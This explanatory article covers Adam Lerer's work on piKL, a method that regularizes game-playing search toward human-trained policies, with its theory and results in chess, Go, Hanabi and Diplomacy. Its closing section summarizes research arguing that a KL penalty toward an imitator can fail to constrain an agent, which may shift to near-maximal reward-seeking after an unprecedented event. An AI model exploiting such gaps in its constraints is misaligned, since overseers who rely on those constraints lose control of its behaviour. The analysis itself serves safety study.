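# Adam Lerer and piKL: search regularized toward human play

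## Why strong play and human-like play come apart

piKL is a family of search methods for choosing moves in games. An agent that uses piKL looks for moves with a high expected score, but pays a penalty for straying from a policy that a neural network has learned from records of human games. (A policy is a rule that gives each available move a probability in each position.) The methods address a practical difficulty: programs that play very well tend to play unlike people, while programs that copy people often play worse than the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced piKL and tried it in chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once and nobody may send messages. The paper appeared at the International Conference on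 Machine Learning in 2022.

Adam Lerer is one of the piKL paper's eight authors and worked at Meta AI (earlier Facebook AI Research) at the time. The publication list on Lerer's site includes the deep-learning library PyTorch, a neural-network method for computing strategies in games with hidden information, search methods for Hanabi, and several Diplomacy agents, among them Cicero, which negotiates in English. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, October 2023) lists Lerer's employer as Google DeepMind. According to the piKL paper's contributions note, Lerer helped direct the project, formulate piKL-hedge (the version for games with simultaneous moves), evaluate it experimentally and write the paper. Gabriele Farina was mainly responsible for formulating piKL-hedge and handled the theory, Athul Paul Jacob led the research on it,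 and Noam Brown started the project.

### What imitation, self-play and search each lack

Imitation learning trains a network to predict a human player's next action. Few methods predict people better than the resulting imitation policy, but it tends to play worse than the people it learned from. The chess model Maia, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), has several versions, each trained to copy online players within a narrow rating band. Maia1900 learned from roughly 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999. Based on its public record on the Lichess server, Jacob and colleagues judged it to be hundreds of Elo points weaker than the average player in that band, except in bullet chess, where players have little time to think. In Go, imitation networks trained on the games of top experts and masters had stalled at mid-expert level on online servers.

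The weakest Maia models play better than the people they copy, at least when they nearly always choose their most probable move. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often sound. For strong players, averaging their moves doesn't replace the calculation behind them, and the exception for bullet chess fits that explanation. Sampling moves in proportion to their probability makes play weaker. A policy with a 1% chance of blundering on each move will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games. The abstract of the conference version of *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* gives occasional blunders as its example of how imitation falls short of experts.

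In self-play, an agent improves by playing copies of itself, without human data. This works well in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an agent that reaches an equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone) cannot lose on average in a balanced game, against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who must each pick one of ten levers and earn a point only if they pick the same one. One pair that trains together may settle on the fourth lever, and another pair on the seventh. Both pairs score perfectly, but if they swap partners, everyone scores zero.

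Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must pass information through a limited supply of hints and through their moves. Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents that averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

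The evidence is similar, though less stark, in Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with competition. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A single agent built on human data did extremely badly in games with six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed in games with six agents built on human data. More computing power would not necessarily help. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent learning to communicate only through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, however long it trained.

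Search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. It catches many of an imitation policy's blunders, because looking a few moves ahead often exposes them. But an ordinary search maximizes its estimate of the score and gives no weight to what people usually do. If it values two moves at 0.50 and 0.51, it plays the second, even where nine people in ten would play the first and a partner is relying on it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, note that search can produce a policy far from the one it started with, which is a drawback when the partner is a person. In Go, people have found the choices of AlphaZero-style programs, which combine self-play with search, hard to understand even when they could query the program's analysis.

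### An earlier answer: a few observations of the group

Lerer had worked on the convention problem before piKL. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) consider an agent that trains in simulation and then joins a group with established habits. For example, a self-driving car could learn in a virtual world to avoid every collision while driving on the wrong side of the road. They define a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game, so the agent must find the equilibrium that the group already plays.

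Their method adds a term to the self-play objective that rewards the agent for giving high probability to a small set of moves observed in the group. These moves are too few to copy a whole policy from, but they only have to steer training toward the right equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simplified learning rule in which two players take turns adopting the best response to each other. The proof covers games where a convention becomes more attractive to a player when their partner moves toward it. In these games, initializing training with the observed moves never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention, and suitable observations enlarge it.

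They ran three experiments with neural networks:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents cross a grid to reach goals and lose points for collisions. Twenty training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observed moves, two per agent, were enough to steer a newcomer to the group's side. Imitation of the same twenty moves did not produce a competent driver.
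- **Language.** A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. At least 6,840 incompatible codes are possible (20 × 19 × 18). Pairs that had trained separately could not communicate. Imitation alone sufficed for the speaker, whose job is a short lookup table, but failed badly for the listener, who also has to navigate. The combined method worked for both with relatively few observations.
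- **Stag Hunt.** Two agents can gather plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points apiece, and an agent that reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Ordinary self-play did not find joint hunting in any run, because hunting does not pay while the partner is still incompetent at it. With a moderate number of observations from a hunting pair, the combined method often did.

The Stag Hunt result is the most telling of these because the observations led the agent to a convention that was better for both players and that self-play repeatedly failed to find. However, all the partners were artificial, and the method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium, which human players may not. Lerer and Peysakhovich left interaction with people to later work. piKL keeps the combination of reward and human data, but uses the data during search, when the agent is choosing its move,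 by pulling the agent toward a policy learned from a large collection of human games.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

A human-like agent can mean one that predicts human moves, one that people take for a person when they watch it or play with it, or one that people find easy to cooperate with. Researchers can test the first using only human games that the agent did not train on, the second by asking human judges, and the third by measuring the scores that people reach when they play with the agent.

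The other-play experiments give a reason to distinguish predicting human play from cooperating with people, since an agent can be a better partner without copying human habits. Hu and colleagues used no human games to train their Hanabi agents. They trained them with partners who saw the card colours randomly relabelled, so that conventions that depended on a particular colour would fail. Twenty board game club members, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, though the sample was small. The researchers noted that a closely related agent used colour hints in a way that is easy to understand but that experienced players typically don't use.

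Jacob and colleagues measure how well a policy predicts human moves, mainly by top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the policy's most probable move is the one the human played. In Diplomacy, they calculate this separately for each order to a unit. They measure strength in games against other programs. They did not have people play against the agents or judge how human the agents seemed, so their results are only indirect evidence about cooperation with people.

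### The penalty and what it does

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For the agent's policy π and a fixed anchor policy τ, here the imitation policy, it is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a)),

where the sum runs over the available moves a and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Let Q(a) be the expected value of move a. The agent then maximizes

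U(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. A very large λ keeps the agent very close to the anchor policy, and as λ approaches zero, the agent takes the move with the highest value.

When only one player has a choice to make, so that each Q(a) is a fixed number, the best policy has an exact formula. Define

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) over all moves and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ · log(π*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · log Z. Put this into the objective and it becomes

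U(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The agent cannot affect the first term. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the unique optimum. The optimal π(a) is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), and Hu and colleagues use the rule in this form for Hanabi. They add that in fully cooperative games, where an agent does not need to be unpredictable, always taking the most probable move under this formula works better than sampling from it.

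Suppose human players choose among moves A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy τ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C is a blunder: Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), λ = 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| C is the best move: Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), λ = 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C is the best move: Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), λ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

When C is a blunder, the agent almost never plays it. It still prefers A to B by two to one, as people do, even though the two moves are equally good. An agent that only maximized value would have no reason to keep that preference, but a partner may depend on it. When C is the best move, the agent's play depends on λ. At λ = 0.1 it plays C more often than any other move, and at λ = 1 it plays almost as people do.

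The ratio between two moves makes the role of λ easier to see:

π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

An advantage equal to λ multiplies a move's odds by e, about 2.7. In the example, people play A six times as often as C, so C's advantage of 0.2 makes it more likely than A only when λ is below about 0.11.

The penalty also differs between dropping a move and playing one more often. Removing the blunder produces a divergence of about 0.10, whereas raising C from 0.10 to 0.45 produces one of about 0.41. With a moderate λ, the agent will therefore drop human mistakes more readily than it will adopt unusual ideas. If scores range from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, a higher score can multiply a move's odds relative to another move by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A brilliant move therefore can't overtake people's favourite if they play the favourite more than about 22,000 times as often. If the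 anchor policy gives a move zero probability, the agent never plays it.

The formula takes the values Q as given, but in a real game they depend on what all the players do next, and a search has to estimate them.

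## Tree search kept close to human moves in chess and Go

In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board. This suits Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly explores promising lines of play and averages the values it finds. MCTS does not suit Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use the standard search from AlphaZero-style programs. They gave it networks trained on human games and tuned one constant.

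### How the search works

The search builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one. Each iteration, or playout, has three steps:

1. Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c_puct · τ(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1).
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, and a neural network estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win).
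3. It uses this estimate to update the averages and counts for every move on the path.

Q(s,a) is the move's average value so far for the player making it. The prior τ(s,a) is the probability that the human-trained policy gives the move. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of earlier playouts that tried it, and the sum is the total count for all moves in the position. The constant c_puct sets the weight of the prior relative to the values. Programs differ in the Q they assign to a move that no playout has tried. Jacob and colleagues use the plain average over the moves already tried in that position. After the last playout, the agent's policy is each move's share of the visits at the root.

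In the earlier example, moves A, B and C have priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the search has visited them 10, 5 and 1 times and found average values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the formula with c_puct = 2 gives scores of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.70, so the next playout tries C. If the averages stay the same, the playout after that also tries C, and the one after that returns to A, because C's bonus shrinks with each visit. C gets more visits than its human popularity would give it only if its average value stays higher than the others.

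### Why this amounts to a KL penalty

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximately solve a penalized problem much like piKL's. Let N be the total number of visits at a position and π(a) the share that went to move a. Leaving aside the "+ 1" in the formula, the bonus for a move equals λ · τ(a)/π(a), where

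λ = c_puct · √N / N.

Each playout therefore goes to the move with the highest Q(a) + λ · τ(a)/π(a). This sum is also the rate at which the objective

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π)

rises when π(a) grows. In other words, the search gives its next visit to the move whose share is most worth increasing. At the optimum the sum has the same value α for every move, so π(a) = λ · τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α chosen to make the probabilities add up to one.

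In the main text of the piKL paper, this objective has a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward the agent for moving away from human play. Grill and colleagues use a minus sign, as the derivation requires. Their formula for λ also has N + k in the denominator, where k is the number of legal moves. In an appendix, Jacob and colleagues set k to zero, because a Go position can have 362 legal moves and their searches made only 49 visits below the root. With c_puct = 2, λ is then 2/7, or about 0.29. Since λ shrinks as N grows, a longer search with the same c_puct moves further from human play.

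The approximation is rough at this scale. Grill and colleagues prove that, if the values stay fixed, each move's share of visits is within (k − 1)/(k + N) of the exact solution, where k is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. For 30 legal moves and 49 visits, that bound is 0.37, which is too loose to guarantee much.

The divergence here is KL(τ‖π), but piKL uses KL(π‖τ) for simultaneous moves. The direction changes the resulting policy. In the earlier three-move example with λ = 0.1, KL(π‖τ) cut the probability of the blunder C from 10% to 0.2%, while KL(τ‖π) would cut it only to 2%. When C was the best move, KL(π‖τ) raised its probability to 45%, while KL(τ‖π) would raise it to 59%. Jacob and colleagues chose KL(π‖τ) for simultaneous moves because it made the theory and implementation easier. In their experience, the exact penalty mattered less than using some reasonable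 regularized search.

### Better prediction and stronger play

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used the Maia models for ratings of 1100–1199, 1500–1599 and 1900–1999. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. Each search ran 50 playouts. The chess tests excluded the first five moves by each player and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

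To measure strength, they ran 1,000 games at each setting between the search and the raw model (the same network without search). Both sides sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, and a draw counted as half a win.

| c_puct | λ at 49 visits | Chess accuracy (Maia1900) | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
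| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Accuracy and strength both rise as c_puct falls from 10 to 2. Below 2, strength keeps rising but accuracy falls, and at 0.5 the search predicts human moves less accurately than the raw model does. The accuracy gains are small, about one percentage point in chess and 0.7 in Go, but the standard errors are about 0.1 or less.

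The win rates could partly reflect blunders, since a raw model that samples its moves will sometimes make them. But when both sides sampled in a way that strongly favoured their most probable moves, the search at c_puct = 2 still won 86% of chess games and 85% of Go games, so such blunders don't explain most of its advantage. A win rate of 88% corresponds to about 350 Elo points, but no people took part, and the search had the unusual advantage of predicting its opponent's replies with the same model that produced them. Jacob and colleagues took the result as clear evidence that a well-tuned search could match 1900-rated players better than Maia1900 does. The result makes this likely but does not show how strong the search would be against those players.

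Search improved prediction accuracy most for stronger players and for games with more thinking time. At the best setting for each model, it added 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6. Jacob and colleagues conclude that stronger players, and players with more time, plan further ahead, so a model that also plans predicts them better.

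Top-1 accuracy considers only the most probable move, so they also measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a policy gives more probability to the moves people actually played. They calculated it from the exact solution of the penalized problem rather than from visit shares, which would make the result infinite if a single human move had no visits. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. This means the search gave the human move 2 to 3% more probability on (geometric) average. It slightly improved the whole distribution as well as its top choice.

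A program does not predict human moves accurately just because it plays well. On the Go games, Jacob and colleagues tested three networks from KataGo, a leading self-play program, whose strength ranged from upper amateur to superhuman. The networks matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the professionals' moves, while the raw imitation model matched 57.8%. The Maia team had found the same in chess. The best version of the self-play engine Leela matched 46% of human moves, and the best Maia model matched 53%.

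### Does search help or harm prediction?

The Maia team had reached the opposite conclusion about search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* compared Maia with a version that ran ten playouts, and the search version was 5 to 10 points less accurate. Running more playouts made no difference. Maia therefore predicts moves without search.

A follow-up report from the same group also found that MCTS harmed prediction. Jacob and colleagues replied that the group had used a standard engine's parameters, which its developers tune for strength. Their own results partly support this explanation, since accuracy falls when c_puct is too low. They showed that search can help, but they did not reproduce the full size of the earlier loss. The largest fall in their chess results was 3.7 points, for Maia1100 at c_puct = 0.5.

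A recent result suggests that whether search helps match human moves depends on more than c_puct. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2, a later version of Maia, to 16 chess champions. The adapted model matched 45.5% of the champions' moves, but accuracy fell to 26.3% when they added MCTS with c_puct = 1.5 and 100 playouts. By the formula above, λ was 0.15, about the same as in the c_puct = 1 row of the table, where search still helped Maia1900. They attribute the drop to search's broader exploration, but the quality of the value estimates or the handling of untried moves could also be responsible. Search did bring the model closer to the champions on a measure that compares distributions of board changes, although they warn that it may only have smoothed the distribution.

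### Newer models of human play

Imitation models have improved considerably since piKL. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the separate Maia models with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads text. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and when they would resign. Athul Paul Jacob is one of its authors. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which represents each square of the board separately and also sees the previous seven positions. They compared the models on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

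| Model | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

Averaged over players of all ratings, search now adds little to the prediction of human moves. It gave Allie 0.2 points, while Maia-3 used a better network, with fewer than a quarter of the parameters, to score more than a point higher than Allie with search. Some of piKL's original gain may therefore have come from making up for weaknesses in the older imitation models. However, Allie's search improved prediction for players rated 2300 and above.

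Allie also provides the test against people that piKL lacked. Zhang and colleagues had four versions of Allie and a Maia baseline play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version made 50 playouts for every move. Another made 50 on average but spent more of them where it expected a person to think longer. Against opponents rated around 2500, the versions performed as follows:

- without search, sampling its moves: 2136
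- without search, always playing its most probable move: 2260
- with 50 playouts for every move: 2318
- with playouts allocated by predicted thinking time: 2528

Avoiding unlikely moves accounts for only part of the improvement, so the search also adds strength that imitation lacks. Both search versions still matched 55.9% of human moves. This is good support for piKL's claim that search can bring imitation closer to expert strength without making it less human-like, at least as measured by move prediction. Opponents knew they were playing a bot, so the games do not show whether they would have mistaken Allie for a person.

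Search improves predictions much more for the strongest players. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, conjectured that imitation models would struggle to predict grandmasters' moves better than ordinary engines do, because the best players usually play near-optimal moves. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, combined an imitation model with an engine. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, the engine Stockfish evaluates them, and a small network learns from human games how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

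Carlson also trained matched versions with and without the engine's evaluations. For players rated above 2800, the version without them improved on Maia-3's cross-entropy by only about 0.5%, so extra training data does not explain the gain. Unlike piKL, which applies a fixed penalty, Carlson's method learns how to use the engine's evaluations. The system had no engine input for blitz players rated below 2800, so it does not show whether search would improve Maia-3's predictions for most players.

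Undetected cheating could inflate the chess result, since people who secretly use engines are easier to predict with one. Carlson removed known bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which made up most of the raw data above 3000. The results in Go make cheating a less likely explanation. David Wu, who led piKL's chess and Go research, created the Go program KataGo. Since 2024, it has included a network trained on human games that takes the player's rank and the year into account, and it can combine this network with its search to play in a human style. Carlson used this network in place of Maia-3 and KataGo's search in place of Stockfish. Search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but it improved cross-entropy by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for games from 2025. Professionals could not yet study with superhuman programs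 in 2014–15, so the agreement between their moves and the search probably reflects their own calculation.

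## The piKL algorithm and its tests in Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe divided into 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. On each turn, seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets to hold, move, support another unit or convoy an army across water, then reveal them together. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If the game ends in a draw, researchers usually score it by sum of squares, which divides the square of a player's number of centres by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11%. An even share among seven players is 14.3%. Players can rarely win without help, and in the no-press version they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

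### Why simultaneous moves need a different search

Tree search has to make players move in some order, which distorts a game where they move simultaneously. Suppose an attacker can strike either of two centres and the defender has one unit to guard them. If the attacker moves first in the tree, the defender always blocks the attack, and if the defender moves first, the attacker always strikes the unguarded centre. Neither result is right when both choose simultaneously, because each player should be unpredictable.

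Regret minimization instead simulates the same turn many times and lets every player adjust. A player's regret is the difference between what the best fixed action would have scored in hindsight and what the player actually scored. Hedge, a standard method for keeping regret low, sets the policy for round t to

π_t(a) ∝ exp(Q_{t−1}(a) / κ_{t−1}),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Q_{t−1}(a) is the average score that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far. The temperature κ shrinks as the rounds go on, so the policy gradually concentrates on the actions with the best record.

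In a two-player zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss), the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, Hedge guarantees only a weaker property called a coarse correlated equilibrium, which means that, given the joint record of play, no player would have done better by committing to one fixed action. For example, two players who score by matching might both choose left in half the rounds and both choose right in the rest. They always match, so neither has any regret. But their average policies are both 50/50, and if they sample from these independently, they match only half the time.

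### piKL-hedge step by step

piKL-hedge gives each player an anchor policy τ and a penalty weight λ. It then repeats the first three of these steps:

1. Each player sets their policy to π_t(a) ∝ exp((Q_{t−1}(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ_{t−1} + λ)).
2. Each player samples one action from this policy.
3. Each player works out what every one of their own actions would have scored against the others' sampled actions, and updates the averages Q.
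4. After the last round, the program averages each player's policies over all the rounds. The agent uses its own average policy to choose its real move.

When λ = 0, the update is ordinary Hedge. As κ approaches zero, the update becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula for a single player, except that Q depends on what the other players have learned to do.

Sampling makes the method computationally feasible. If seven players have 30 actions each, there are about 22 billion combinations. A round of piKL-hedge evaluates only about 200 of them, because it compares each player's 30 actions against one sample of the other players' choices.

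If the anchor is uniform, τ(a) is the same for every action and cancels out, which leaves π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ). When all players follow this rule and their values Q reflect one another's policies, they are in a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 to describe players who make mistakes, but make serious ones less often. Jacob and colleagues describe piKL as a generalization of it that adds a learned estimate of which actions people favour. They illustrated the uniform case with Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three fields and the higher bid wins each field. As λ rose, the policy moved toward the anchor and became easier to exploit.

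### A choice between left and right

A small coordination game shows what the anchor adds. Two players each choose left or right and score 1 if they match. People usually choose left, so both anchors give it a probability of 0.8. If both players choose left with probability p, the advantage of left over right is p − (1 − p), and an equilibrium must satisfy

p / (1 − p) = 4 · exp((2p − 1) / λ).

At λ = 0.5, the only solution is p ≈ 0.96, so the players adopt the human convention and follow it more consistently than people do. With a uniform anchor and the same λ, the only equilibrium is 50/50, and the players match half the time.

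At λ = 0.1, there are three solutions. In one, both players almost always choose left. In another, they choose right more than 99.9% of the time. The third, at p ≈ 0.41, is unstable and lies between the other two. Both players would prefer left, since the penalty for each is about 0.16 if they always choose right and only 0.02 if they always choose left. But a player who switches from right to left alone loses nearly the whole point for matching. The solution favoring right appears once λ falls below about 0.22.

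The penalty therefore lowers the value of unusual play and starts the search on the human side of the tipping point. When λ is small, only this starting point favours the human convention, and a few unlucky samples in the early rounds can undo its effect.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied piKL to a similar problem in language models, which may generate one answer to a question but pick another when asked to judge the options. In the game, a generator is instructed to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and chooses one from a list. A discriminator receives only the answer and predicts which kind it is. Both score if the prediction is right. For a question about Barack Obama's birthplace, they could score perfectly by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. To avoid such conventions, the method keeps both players close to the language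 model's initial probabilities. On a set of difficult school science questions, it raised the accuracy of a small model, LLaMA-7B, from 47.3% to 58.3%. Results on other tests were mixed. On grade-school mathematics it was about level with a majority vote, and on one test of helpfulness and honesty the larger LLaMA-13B did better with the discriminator alone.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues' first theorem limits how far the average policy can move from the anchor. After T rounds,

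KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (R/T + D) / λ,

where R is the player's regret, counting the penalty, and D is an upper bound on the rewards. As the average regret R/T goes to zero, the limit approaches D/λ. The theorem is worded as if the divergence itself tended to D/λ, but the proof gives only an upper bound. If all actions are equally good, for example, the policy converges to the anchor and the divergence goes to zero.

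The bound is loose at the settings that matter here. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it excludes only divergences above 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). An agent that always played an action people choose once in 22,000 times would still satisfy it. At λ = 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats. In the left–right game, always choosing right has a divergence of only 1.6 nats, so it satisfies the bound even at λ = 0.5, where the equilibrium calculation rules it out.

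The second theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game without the penalty. Neither player can gain more than λβ by deviating, where β is the logarithm of 1/τ(a) for the anchor's least likely action a. If that action has a probability of one in a thousand, β is about 6.9, so the limit on the gain is about 0.007 at λ = 0.001, which is close to optimal play, but 0.69 at λ = 0.1.

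The two theorems are never informative at the same time. No policy can have a divergence above β, so the first theorem is informative only if λβ is greater than D, which in effect means the penalty is strong. No player can gain more than D by deviating, so the second is informative only if λβ is less than D, when the penalty is weak.

Diplomacy has seven players, so the second theorem does not apply. Jacob and colleagues do prove that piKL's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the learning rate, which controls how fast κ shrinks, is small enough. Bakhtin and colleagues later removed that condition. Both proofs assume a fixed learning rate, but the experiments used a heuristic one that changed from round to round. The guarantee also covers only a single simulated turn with estimated scores, not a whole game. The evidence for piKL in Diplomacy is therefore mainly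 experimental.

### The Diplomacy experiments

On each turn, the agent piKL-HedgeBot takes up to 30 of the most probable actions for each player from an imitation network, where an action is a full set of orders for all of a player's units. A value network trained on human games estimates the outcome of each combination of actions one turn ahead, and the agent runs 512 rounds of piKL-hedge with the imitation network as the anchor. Two other agents, HedgeBot and RMBot, use the same networks and candidate actions without a penalty, and RMBot uses regret matching instead of Hedge. Even these unpenalized searches consider only actions that people are fairly likely to choose.

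Jacob and colleagues measured accuracy on 226 human games held out for validation. They measured strength in two ways. In the first, one agent played about 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. In the second, they filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents: five from earlier work, the imitation policy, RMBot and one version of piKL-HedgeBot. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

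| Agent | Against six imitation agents | In the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% ± 1.4 | 15.6% ± 0.6 |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% ± 1.7 | 29.9% ± 0.7 |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% ± 1.7 | 32.9% ± 0.7 |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% ± 1.7 | 31.8% ± 0.7 |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% ± 1.7 | 31.9% ± 0.7 |
| HedgeBot (no penalty) | 46.5% ± 1.7 | 31.7% ± 0.7 |

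At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and in games against that policy it scored well above the even share of 14.3%. With a light penalty of λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with about 46% for HedgeBot and RMBot, which use ordinary search, and its accuracy was about 6% higher than theirs. The difference in score is about 2.6 standard errors, which is reasonably strong evidence, although λ = 0.001 was the best of five values tried.

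A likely reason for the higher score is that piKL-hedge applies the penalty to all seven players. It therefore models the other six as playing somewhat like people, while an unpenalized search models them as maximizing their scores. This helps against imitation agents, especially here, where they used the same network as the anchor. But the same λ sets how human the agent's own play is and how human the others' play is assumed to be, and later work separated the two.

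The advantage nearly disappears in the mixed pool, which is a harder test because the opponents vary. The λ = 0.001 agent scored 32.9% and RMBot 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, but the two agents often competed in the same games for shares of the same total, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Jacob and colleagues describe their agent as outperforming all the others in the pool, but the data are equally consistent with a tie between it and RMBot.

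The λ = 0.1 agent was weak in this setting. It scored 15.6%, barely above an even share and less than half of RMBot's 36.8% in the same pool, though it still beat the imitation policy's 10.2%. (The results for this pool also list SearchBot, an agent from 2020, at 36.1%. This is almost certainly a misprint for 16.1%, since the eight scores should average about 14.3%.)

No single λ was best for both playing strength and accuracy in predicting human orders. The setting that matched imitation in accuracy lost most of the strength gained from search, and the strongest setting was less accurate than imitation. Search did not clearly improve on imitation's accuracy at any setting, although it had in chess and Go. One turn of lookahead may be too short to capture plans that take several turns to develop. Still, the penalized agents were far closer to human play than agents trained by self-play were.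 DORA matched 29.1% of human orders, and a related agent that began its self-play from a human policy matched 37.8%.

### Closeness to an imitator and closeness to people

The penalty measures distance from a network's estimate of human play. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay close to such an estimate and still behave very unlike the people being imitated. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator with limited data gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator does very well on the measure that training minimizes, with a divergence of about 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

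Their main theorem, which concerns new situations, assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis, a slightly longer one predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event and reward-maximizing behavior afterward. No past data can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the second some probability. Once such an event occurs, an agent can switch to near-maximal reward with a modest increase in KL. The size of this increase does not depend on how cautious the people were, and it grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

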